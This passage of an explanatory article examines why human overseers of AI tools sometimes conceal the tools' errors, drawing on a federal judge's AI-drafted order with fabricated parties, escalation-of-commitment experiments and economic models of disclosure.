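# Human overseers who conceal AI errors to protect their own reputation

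## What it means for an overseer to conceal an AI error

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask people to check what the systems produce. For example, a doctor reads the clinical note that a language model has drafted, and a lawyer looks up the cases in a generated brief. An overseer is someone whose job includes checking an AI system's output and correcting or reporting its errors. Very often the overseer is also the user, who acts on the output and answers for the result. If that person acts first and finds the mistake later, reporting it honestly means admitting both that the system was wrong and that they trusted it. Some people in this position keep quiet or describe the mistake as something else.

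People hid mistakes to protect their reputations long before AI existed. Most of what researchers know about this behaviour comes from banking, medicine, aviation and law, where people have to decide whether to report mistakes that reflect badly on them. Direct evidence about AI is newer and more limited.

### Why people check AI output, and why the checker is so often the user

AI systems fail in ways that their developers cannot fully foresee. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, lists some of these failures: accuracy that declines as conditions change, breakdowns in unfamiliar situations, attacks that are hard to spot, and results that are unfair or breach someone's privacy. Testing before release catches some of them. Institutions hope that a person watching the system at work will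 catch more, and some lawmakers require this oversight, as the European Union did for high-risk systems in Article 14 of its AI Act. Institutions also want a person who is accountable for the decision, because nobody can sue an AI system or strike it off a professional register.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They distinguish the task layer, where people do the work with the system's help, from the oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. In their example, a tool examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the scan with its help is the user. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches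 for declining accuracy.

In theory, then, these are different people. But the same researchers' example of real-time oversight, which means stopping or changing single outputs before they do harm, is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. That radiologist could easily be the doctor who is about to sign the report. The roles also overlap in schools. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) point out in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* that teachers are the main users of grading tools and also decide the marks.

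The user of an AI tool may also be its checker, a neutral word for whoever judges whether the output was right. The user already has the output on the screen, knows the patient or client, and has the training to judge it. A second expert costs another salary and takes up some of the time the organisation bought the tool to save. A large hospital may have a separate checker, but a doctor in her own practice who uses a program to draft her notes checks them herself.

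### From output to correction

There are five steps from an AI system's mistake to its repair: output, reliance, detection, disclosure and correction. Suppose the scanning tool gives a low probability of bleeding for a patient who has a bleed (output). The radiologist on duty accepts the score and sends the patient home (reliance). The next morning she looks at the scan again and sees the bleed (detection). She tells the patient, the ward and the tool's maintainers that the score was wrong and that she had relied on it (disclosure). The patient returns for treatment, and the maintainers find out whether the tool misses other bleeds of that kind (correction).

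Sometimes an overseer notices an AI error before relying on it. If the radiologist spots the bleed at once and overrules the tool, she has nothing to be embarrassed about, and reporting the error would make her look careful. Reporting is awkward when she acted on the tool's output before she noticed the error.

An error can be lost at every point. If the hospital keeps no record of the score, nobody can compare it with the scan afterwards. If the radiologist puts the tool's finding into her report in her own words, a later reader cannot tell that a machine was involved. She may never look at the scan again, may look and see nothing wrong, or may see the bleed and tell nobody. Or she may report it properly to a manager who files the report and forgets it.

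Gaube and colleagues describe two familiar ways overseers fail, by not detecting a bad output or by not intervening effectively. Concealment fits neither description well. The radiologist who calls her patient back on some pretext has detected the error and intervened, perhaps in time, but she has withheld information that other people need. In the same framework, developers review results over days or weeks to redesign or retrain the system, and they can use only the information that reaches them.

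Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in a month, and its users notice 60 of them and disclose 15. The reporting rate, the share of detected errors that people disclose, is 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. A manager who reads the error log sees only those 15. She cannot tell from it that users noticed another 45, or which of those they should have reported. A low reporting rate does not by itself prove concealment, because many of the undisclosed errors may have been trivial slips that a user corrected immediately.

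### Three conditions

An overseer conceals an AI error when they know about it and either withhold it from someone entitled to know or misdescribe it to that person.

An overseer conceals an error only if she knows about it, so missing an error or merely suspecting one does not count. The line between suspicion and knowledge is not sharp, because people can be more or less sure. A workable test is what the overseer does when nothing is at stake. If she corrects a wrong figure in her own copy of a document, she knows it is wrong, whatever she says later.

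Entitlement to know about the error is the condition people will argue about most. It can come from a law, a professional rule or a contract. A person can also be entitled to know because they are about to act on the false output, or because they have asked a direct question that they have standing to ask. A patient is entitled to hear that a diagnosis was wrong, but a curious colleague is not. The team that maintains the AI tool has a clear claim if the hospital has told its staff to report errors to that team, and a weak one if the hospital has given no such instruction. A reporting rule can therefore turn an innocent silence into concealment, which is one reason why counts of concealed errors may not be comparable between workplaces.

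The last condition covers silence as well as true statements that hide the error. "There was a problem with the file" may be accurate and still not tell the listener that an AI made up half of the file's contents.

The definition deliberately leaves out motive. People hide errors to protect their reputation, but also to spare a colleague, to avoid paperwork or because a lawyer told them to say nothing, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Anyone who alleges that an overseer hid an error to protect their reputation has to show that the three conditions are met and then show the motive separately. The definition also leaves out harm, so a concealed error counts even if it hurts nobody.

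### What concealment is easily confused with

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. From outside it can look exactly like concealment, because a wrong output stands and nobody mentions it, but it doesn't meet the first condition because the person does not know about the error. The health news site DHInsights reported on experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the patients' results showed this, yet the physicians did not notice. They did about as badly as lay people had done in an earlier study. However, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so it would be a mistake to assume that any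 given overseer tends to defer to the machine.

Deliberately not checking for an error is closer to concealment. An analyst might recommend a company's shares based on an AI summary of its accounts, then suspect a week later that one of the figures is too high. She could check the original filing in two minutes but doesn't. Because she only suspects an error, the first condition isn't met and she isn't concealing one, though she may have avoided checking for the same reason she would have hidden an error. Criminal courts in several countries treat some deliberate ignorance, called wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge. Here it is useful to keep the two separate, because a rule requiring people to report known errors doesn't cover someone who has avoided finding out about them. If a client asks whether she is confident in the figure and she says yes, she is hiding a doubt that the client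 arguably has a right to know about, even if the figure turns out to be correct.

Quiet correction means fixing an error without telling anyone that it occurred. The same correction can be ordinary editing or concealment, depending on who has relied on the draft and who is entitled to know about the error. Suppose a doctor opens an AI-drafted note, sees a dose of 50 milligrams where she had dictated 5, and changes it before anyone else reads it. This is ordinary editing, because no one has relied on the draft, the record is now right, and the patient has no claim to be told about a mistake in a draft. But if the hospital is testing the drafting program and has asked its doctors to log every wrong dose, the people running the trial are entitled to know. A doctor who says nothing conceals the error from them, though not from the patient. If a nurse has already read the note and given the drug,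 the silent change conceals the error from almost everyone concerned and also destroys evidence.

A person can also admit an error but conceal its source. For example, a consultant might tell a client that a false figure was a typing error when an AI tool made it up. This is concealment if the consultant knows where the figure came from, but only a mistake if he believes it was a typing error. The source may matter more to the client than the single error, because without knowing it the client has no reason to distrust the forty other figures the tool produced.

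Open denial also differs from concealment. When shown the evidence, the consultant insists that the figure is correct. He may be stubborn or lying, but the client has the evidence too and can take it to someone else. Denial starts to become concealment when only the consultant has the documents that would settle the matter.

### An experiment with nothing to hide

Wrong outputs can survive a check even when the checker has no reputation at stake. Goulas and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and the proposed mark was always wrong. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was, and the fair mark was 2. The researchers assigned the teachers at random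 to one version or the other, and told them, also at random, either that a colleague had proposed the mark or that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then gave the mark that they thought the work deserved. The outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = | teacher's mark − fair mark |

In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.39 points when the proposed mark carried a colleague's name and 1.59 when it carried the AI label, an unadjusted difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. The 22 percent figure in the paper's summary comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, which puts the difference at 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference. That estimate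 is imprecise, but in a model combining both versions, the direction of the error also mattered. So the teachers more readily let an unfairly low mark stand when they believed AI had given it.

The effect is modest on a ten-point scale. Perhaps more strikingly, teachers under both labels ended up well over a point away from a fair mark they could have worked out by counting. The researchers' explanation, that strictness makes an algorithm look competent, is less well supported than the effect. They asked about perceived ability only after the teachers had given their marks. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label raised the grader's standing.

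In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary of the study from August 2026, Megalokonomou said that the team wanted to test the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work. The study is most useful here as a contrast to concealment, because the teachers had no earlier reliance to defend. None of them had chosen the grading system, given the wrong mark or passed it on to a student, so a correction would have exposed only a mistake by the colleague or the machine. Errors still got through, so an uncorrected AI error in a real workplace is, by itself, poor evidence that someone hid it. The experiment is also limited because a mark of 5 does not show whether the teacher overlooked the error or saw it and let it pass. Some of the teachers presumably saw it, since they had the list in front of them.

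### A hard case: Judge Wingate's order

On 20 July 2025 Henry T. Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order blocking a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. According to Robinson's (2026) report on the later appeal, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

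Lawyers on both sides, not the judge, noticed these errors, according to Corder (2025) in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi’s anti-DEI law*. On 22 July the state attorney general's office, after consulting the plaintiffs, asked for a correction. The next day Wingate removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected one. The new order had a filing stamp of 20 July, although he had signed it on 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The state then asked him to restore the original order to the docket and clarify what had happened. On 1 August he refused, called the errors clerical, and wrote that no further explanation was warranted.

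Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the judge on 6 October whether anyone in his chambers had used AI. The judge replied in a letter of 21 October to the head of the federal courts' administrative office (Wingate, 2025). He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as "a foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. He said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". He explained that by "clerical" he had meant that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm certain information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgement on the merits.

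A year later, on 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and ordered a new judge for the case. It imposed no sanction and relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose.

Whether Judge Wingate concealed the error depends on whom he is supposed to have concealed it from. The parties already knew the order was wrong, because they had told him so. Later readers might not have known. Grassley complained that the corrected order neither mentioned the earlier one nor was marked as altered. Wingate answered that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy of the original. Even if both were right, someone who read only the new order would not have known about the error. The appeals judges wrote that they were "lucky" that the state had attached the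 original to a later motion (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

The replacement order also still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned in July 2025. It is unclear whether Wingate knew. He seems more likely to have missed the error than to have hidden it, since a judge who knew that reporters had spotted a false citation would have had good reason to remove it.

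Withholding the AI tool's role comes closest to meeting the definition. Wingate, or at least his chambers, did not disclose it until October, so the third condition looks met. The second is doubtful, although the parties had asked how the errors arose and a court of appeal has an obvious interest in the answer. *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that Wingate held that nothing required a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected, and that the request for clarification went beyond what the federal rules allow. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that interim guidance for the federal courts, issued the day before his refusal, only suggested that people who use AI consider whether to disclose it. His own court was stricter with lawyers. In September 2025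 a magistrate judge there ordered an attorney in another case to explain under oath how citations to non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

Whether the first condition was met is unknown, because Wingate's letter does not say when he learned that the clerk had used Perplexity. If he knew by 1 August, "clerical" misdescribed the cause to people who had just asked about it. If he found out later, the word was a careless guess. It was a poor description in either case. The federal rule he invoked gives him some support, since it covers errors of "oversight or omission" as well as clerical mistakes. But most readers would take a clerical error to be a writing or copying mistake, and the error here involved a claim that a law had already shut down programmes at three institutions, which is the kind of fact on which an emergency order rests. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order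 With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

His motive is equally hard to establish. Wingate wrote that he took the order down so that litigants, including those without lawyers, would not cite a flawed draft in future cases. That is a respectable reason, but stamping the original "withdrawn" would have served the purpose just as well.

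## Why people defend decisions they are responsible for

Outsiders can rarely establish why someone like Judge Wingate described an error as he did, but experimenters can give the same bad news to people who made a decision and to people who inherited it, and compare their reactions. Psychologists have been doing this for fifty years, mostly with investments. They are looking for escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. The usual explanation is self-justification, in which people reinterpret the evidence so that their own past decision still looks right.

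### Staw's experiment

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the first of these experiments in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a fictitious company with falling earnings. The company could give an extra $10 million for research and development to either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Students in the main condition read ten years of sales and profit figures, chose a division and briefly explained why. The scenario then moved forward five years, and the students could split another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

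Staw varied two things at random. Half of the students learned that the division that got the $10 million had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and half learned the reverse. Separately, half of the students had made the first choice themselves, and the rest read that another executive had made it. The table shows how much of the $20 million the students gave, on average, to the division that had received the $10 million.

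| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Another executive made it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

Students who had made the first choice gave the division more than students who had inherited it, by less than $1 million after good results and about $3.5 million after bad ones. This interaction made the experiment famous. A simple belief that struggling divisions need more money doesn't explain it, because students who inherited the decision would then have increased their spending just as sharply after bad results. Nor does simple fondness for one's own choice, which should have produced a similar gap after good results.

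The experiment does not show that anyone wasted money, because the students had no estimate of what either division would earn from further investment, so nobody could say what the right split was. Even the students who had made a failing choice gave about a third of the money to the other division.

### Bankers and their bad loans

Students spending imaginary money have little to lose, so Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for the same behaviour among bank executives. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank estimates how much of the loan it will lose and sets that amount aside as a provision. If it gives up on repayment, it writes the loan off. Both steps are admissions that the loan went wrong, and managers have some freedom over when to take them. If executives put off admitting that their own loans have failed, banks should recognise more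 losses after those executives leave. In data on 132 Californian banks over nine years, turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions and more write-offs.

This fits the laboratory result, but it has other possible explanations. Banks with many bad loans are more likely to lose their managers, and the losses might have appeared on the books soon anyway. New chief executives can also blame early losses on their predecessor, and a poor first year makes the following years look better.

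In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar studied Indian banks where chief executives retire at a fixed age, so their departures have nothing to do with the bank's performance. The incoming executives still raised provisions for future bad loans, and they also cut lending. Sarkar attributes this to newcomers being more cautious because they know less about the bank's borrowers. The study also found that "evergreening", where a bank lends a failing borrower more money so that it appears to be repaying, could not explain the results. The higher provisions in these banks therefore gave no sign that the previous executives had been covering up bad loans.

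The pattern also appears outside banking. Chulkov and Barron's *Escalation of commitment and CEO departures* examined more than 3,000 American firms between 1992 and 2018 and found significant changes in the financial statements firms published after a chief executive left. It interprets these changes as successors backing out of failing commitments. However, its theory concerns executives who resigned or were fired, the cases in which poor performance is most likely to have caused the departure.

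Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that new managers recognise more losses than the people they replace, but much weaker evidence about why. A newcomer has no past judgement to defend, no reputation tied to the old loans and less inside knowledge. All three change at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### How well the finding has held up

In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues published the most thorough summary of the experiments, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that drew on more than 160 studies. Personal responsibility for the original decision was associated with more escalation, as were money and time already spent, a threat to the decision maker's ego, and closeness to completion. People escalated less when they had information about what else they could do with the money. This appears to support Staw, but pooling cannot correct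 for failed experiments that nobody published, and attempts to repeat his experiment have often failed.

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the largest effect, where students get bad news about their own choice. They observed no escalation.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, expected the effect to appear in marketing decisions too. They obtained Staw's original materials, changed the research budget to an advertising or product design budget, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. Students gave their original choice an average of 54.1 percent of the new money after bad results and about 55 percent after good results. Staw's figures were 64.8 and 46.0 percent. In five of the seven comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction from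 Staw's. Some groups had as few as 11 students, so a single null result would mean little, but seven comparisons with no consistent direction are harder to dismiss. However, all of the students made the first choice themselves. Without a group that inherited that choice, Armstrong and colleagues could test only whether bad results increase spending, not how much responsibility adds.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did include such a group. They translated Staw's case into Polish and collected 365 usable responses, about 50 percent more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83), and Staw's interaction did not appear either (p = 0.70). The sample was large enough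 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

They left out one step of Staw's experiment, in which students had to write down a reason for their first choice. Writing down a reason may make people feel more bound by it. The omission could explain the failure, but I doubt it explains much, since the students in the marketing experiments also wrote down their reasons and did not escalate.

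Other recent attempts to replicate Staw's result have had more success. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans before collecting data, reports "partial support" for it. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. FORRT's online atlas of replications is less encouraging. Its *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry lists one failed replication and one with mixed results, and it leaves out the failures from the 1980s and 1990s.

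Responsibility probably makes people more attached to a failing choice, but less reliably than Staw's table suggests. The effect seems to depend partly on how clear the bad news is. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly allocate money to market a software product. At first, some received ambiguous feedback and others received clear feedback. When the results later turned bad for everyone, only those who had started with ambiguous feedback put in more money.

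An often-cited 1987 study concluded that people responsible for a failed decision seek out information that supports it. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports a flaw in that study's materials and three experiments that did not reproduce its result. Responsible people searched for evidence as fairly as everyone else, but they gave higher ratings to information that favoured investing than to information against it, and this accounted for part of their extra spending. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily search fairly by reading as much from one side as from the other, but may not notice that they are weighing the two sides differently.

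Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed another, less psychological explanation for the effect of responsibility in 2009. People who choose a division prefer it, presumably because something in the figures persuaded them, whereas many people who inherit the decision would have chosen the other division. The first group may therefore invest more after bad news because more of its members believe in the division, not because they are protecting their egos. Staw's interaction is evidence against this fully explaining his own data, but many later experiments compare the two groups only after bad news, when preference and self-justification would produce the same result.

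### Self-respect and reputation

People may defend a bad decision to protect their self-image or their reputation. Escalation experiments often don't separate these motives. In Staw's experiment, students wrote their names on their answers so that he could match the two parts, and they knew that a researcher would read their reasons.

The two motives should lead to different behaviour when nobody is watching. Suppose the analyst who recommended a company's shares on the strength of an AI summary opens the original filing at home and finds that profits were a fifth lower than the summary stated. If she is protecting her opinion of herself, she has as much reason to explain the gap away in private as in public. She may decide that the summary used a different definition of profit and leave the summary's figure in her own spreadsheet. If she cares only about what others think, she has no reason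 to fool herself. She corrects the spreadsheet, perhaps sells her own shares, and says nothing to her clients.

Only the second analyst conceals an error in the sense defined earlier, because the first has convinced herself that there was no error. (The next section covers people who know the truth and hide it.) A promise not to punish people who report errors might persuade the second analyst to speak up, but it would have little effect on the first, who doesn't think she has anything to report.

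Evidence about which motive drives escalation is mixed. In the 2012 meta-analysis, threats to the ego were associated with more escalation, while public evaluation of the decision made little difference. The biased judgements that Schultze and colleagues found also look more like self-deception than an attempt to impress others. On the other hand, Białek and colleagues recruited people through social media and a paid online panel, where participants have little reputation to protect, and found no effect. That result would be expected if the motive were mainly reputation, but also if the effect were weak. Collecting names does not seem to be enough to produce the effect, since Armstrong and colleagues did so in one of their experiments, as Staw had done, and still found no reliable escalation.

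Persisting with a decision can improve a person's reputation. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who kept going after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. The ratings reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so the observers were not just rewarding people for spending. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, followed this up in three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and concluded that people who escalate their commitment in this way are both more trusted and more trustworthy. A manager who understands this might keep funding a project he knows is failing. However, these observers were judging people who openly stuck with a plan, and they would presumably think less of someone who hid its failure.

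### From investments to AI tools

The argument for expecting the same behaviour from people who oversee AI has three premises:

1. Choosing to rely on an AI tool is a decision.
2. An error by the tool is bad news about that decision.
3. People discount bad news about decisions for which they are responsible.

If all of these hold, a user who has relied on an output will probably be slower than an outsider to accept that it is wrong.

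Whether relying on AI is a decision depends a good deal on who relies on it and how. Staw's students had to choose between two options. A hospital manager who compares two note-drafting programs and persuades the board to buy one is in much the same position. A doctor who finds the program already installed is not, and by her three-hundredth note she may accept the draft with no more thought than she gives the spell checker. She may not feel that she chose anything, and so has less to justify. But she signed the note, and if a patient's lawyer later asks why she trusted the draft, she will have to defend her reliance as though she had chosen it.

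An error in one output does not necessarily mean that relying on the tool was a mistake. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that her tool is good, with 2 percent of its outputs wrong, or poor, with 10 percent wrong. She checks 50 outputs and finds one error. A good tool would produce exactly one error in 50 about 37 percent of the time, and a poor one about 3 percent of the time. She should now be about 93 percent confident that the tool is good. Her continued trust is the correct response to the evidence, though it may look like stubbornness to a colleague who sees only the error.

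Persistence can be reasonable in business too. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model of how managers recommit resources to a project. The model produced what looks like escalation even though nobody in it made a decision error. So continuing to use an AI tool after a mistake is poor evidence of self-justification, and insisting that the mistaken output was right is better evidence. The user in the example has good reason to keep a tool that was wrong in one output out of 50, but she has no reason to defend that output.

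The experiments address only the third premise, and they support it only in part. If the results on ambiguous feedback carry over, the type of error should make a large difference. A lawyer who searches for a cited court case and finds nothing will have trouble believing that it exists. A risk score of 0.3 for a patient who later falls ill is more ambiguous, because the score may have been wrong or the patient may have been one of the three in ten. A doctor who relied on the score can easily prefer the second explanation, and sometimes she will be right. The findings of Schultze and colleagues suggest that her bias may lie in how she interprets the evidence. She may be willing to check the patient's file but too quick to decide that it vindicates the score.

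Choosing an AI system may be more like hiring than investing, because a tool, like an employee, keeps producing work for others to judge. Schultze and colleagues describe two studies from the 1980s in which people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favourably than people who had not made the choice. The same may well be true of a manager who picked an AI system and now reads its error reports.

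However, an AI tool is easier to disown than an employee or an investment plan. A user can protect her self-image by blaming the tool, and there is evidence that people quickly turn against machines. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Those participants had not vouched for the model to anyone, though. Blaming the tool also works badly for someone whose job was to check it. A lawyer who tells a judge that the AI invented a case is also admitting that she never looked it up.

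The argument is most convincing for people who championed a tool and then have to interpret debatable errors, and weakest for people who use a tool by default and come across an obvious fabrication. Even the stronger case rests on analogy, because none of the escalation experiments described above involved AI, and the Greek teachers had not chosen their grading system.

A simple experiment could directly test whether self-justification or concern for reputation makes people lenient about the errors of an AI tool they chose. Researchers could ask everyone which of two tools they prefer, then let half of them choose and give the other half their preferred tool by lottery. Both groups would like their tool equally, but only the first would be responsible for having it. Everyone would see the same errors, some clear and some debatable, and rate how serious they were. Half of each group would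 rate them anonymously and half in front of colleagues. If the people who chose were more lenient than the lottery group even when anonymous, that would point to self-justification. If they were more lenient only in front of colleagues, they would be protecting their reputation.

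## When hiding an error protects a reputation

An analyst who corrects her own spreadsheet and says nothing to her clients knows about the error and has weighed the consequences of telling them against those of staying silent. Economists have studied this kind of calculation since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know their product's faults and managers who know their company's bad news. Their models assume a person who sees the situation clearly and wants others to think well of her. These models can be used to work out when silence would benefit an overseer, but not how often real overseers choose it.

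### Why silence should give people away

Under certain conditions, nobody can gain by withholding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says that there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he tells them the exact number.

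Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) summarises how it happens. The person with the best possible news discloses it to avoid being mistaken for someone with worse news. The person with the second-best news now has the best news among those still silent, and so has the same reason to disclose it, and so on.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. The salesman can always show everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would. Her estimates are therefore never too low. If she understands how salesmen behave, they must also be right on average, so they can't be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by withholding. Milgrom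 calls her attitude "extreme skepticism" because she assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable.

If these conditions held for AI oversight, overseers would have little reason to conceal errors. Suppose a hospital has its radiologists reread every scan the next morning, and everyone knows it. A radiologist whose second reading confirmed the first would say so, and could show the scan to prove it. Colleagues would assume that anyone who said nothing had missed a bleed, so a radiologist who had missed one would gain nothing by staying silent.

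The result depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has the information. Milgrom recognised that this is a strong assumption, because it in effect lets his buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing the assumption by making the amount of data random and impossible to verify, but left that for others.

He did work out the case where the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as she can absorb, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. A manager who has time to read only five lines about a month's work with an AI tool should likewise expect them to describe the five most favourable results.

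### Silence with an innocent explanation

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed this idea. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether managers have no news or are hiding it, so managers release only news that is better than some threshold. Those with bad news get the benefit of the doubt because some silent managers know nothing.

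How much overseers benefit from staying silent depends on how likely they are to be informed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a given threshold, silence looks more like concealment when the silent person is more likely to have information.

Overseers of AI systems usually have a good innocent explanation for reporting no errors. Most outputs are right, and people fail to notice many of the wrong ones, so on most days an honest overseer has nothing to report. She would also find it hard to prove that she has nothing to report. She can show, for example, that one figure matches the original filing, but not that she knows of no errors anywhere else.

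News from outside can weaken her position. Jung and Kwon note that investors sometimes learn of bad news independently, and that managers may then release information showing that things are not as bad as people feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, if a hospital hears from another hospital that its scanning tool misses small bleeds, a radiologist may hurry to explain that this happened to only two of her patients. Her colleagues will then have reason to ask when she found out about those two errors and whether she had been hiding them.

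### Managers who keep a failing project going

In 1989, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut used private information to explain escalation of commitment. Chulkov and Barron adopt their setting, in which some executives are "smart" and others "dumb", and nobody, including the executives themselves, knows which is which. Smart executives are more likely to choose a project that suits the circumstances. An executive finds out before the firm does whether the choice was right. If the executive stops a failing project, the firm learns that the original choice was wrong, so the executive may keep the project going to hide the mistake.

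Chulkov and Barron give formulas for the chance a firm should assign to an executive being smart. Suppose half of executives are smart, and smart ones choose correctly 90 percent of the time while dumb ones do so 50 percent of the time. The firm should put the chance that an executive who stops a project is smart at only 0.17. For an executive who continues, the chance is 0.64 if all failing projects are stopped. If executives secretly continue half of their failing projects, it is 0.56, still higher than the initial 0.50. Executives who hide a failure benefit from this higher estimate because the firm can't distinguish them from those who chose well.

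Staw's students may have been justifying their choices to themselves, but these executives know that the project is failing. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue more generally that reacting to money already spent is often rational, partly because of concern for reputation. There is also some laboratory support. In the experiments in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) found that whether one party knew more than the other played a key role in when people escalated. Berg and his colleagues note that an organisation can change who knows what, which is presumably easier than changing how its managers feel about their past decisions.

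Chulkov and Barron add the option of resigning. Once the firm learns the truth, the executive's reputation falls to what it would have been had she stopped the project, and the firm may also penalize her. She can therefore be better off resigning before then. They found changes in firms' accounts after a chief executive left, such as weak returns and newly discontinued operations. These changes were significant only for unplanned departures, not for planned successions or illness. This fits the theory, although trouble at the firm may also have caused the unplanned departures.

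The closest parallel in AI oversight is a hospital manager who persuaded her board to buy a note-drafting program and then privately learns that it makes more mistakes than its rival. The board would learn that she chose badly if she cancelled the contract, but would learn nothing if she renewed it.

### What one admission costs

A small example with invented numbers can show when an overseer does better by hiding an error. In a group of 1,000 overseers, half are skilled. Skilled overseers rely on a wrong output 10 percent of the time, and the others 30 percent. An overseer who makes this mistake has a 50 percent chance of detecting it later. The audience, perhaps an employer, knows these rates but not who is skilled. Each overseer cares only about the probability the audience assigns to her being skilled, which starts at 0.50.

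The 500 skilled overseers make 50 errors and detect 25 of them. The other 500 make 150 and detect 75. If everyone admits the errors they detect, there are 100 admissions, and 25 of them come from skilled overseers:

belief after admission = 25 / (25 + 75) = 0.25

The remaining 900 overseers say nothing, either because they made no error or because they didn't notice it. Of these, 475 are skilled:

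belief after silence = 475 / (475 + 425) = 0.53

An overseer who admits an error therefore ends up with a reputation of 0.25, while one who hides it ends up with 0.53 if nobody finds out. The audience is right to believe 0.53 about silent overseers as a group, because nearly all of them have nothing to report.

Now suppose that outsiders catch some share *c* of hidden errors, and that being caught hiding one lowers the belief to 0.05. Honesty is at least as good as hiding if:

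0.25 ≥ 0.05*c* + 0.53(1 − *c*)

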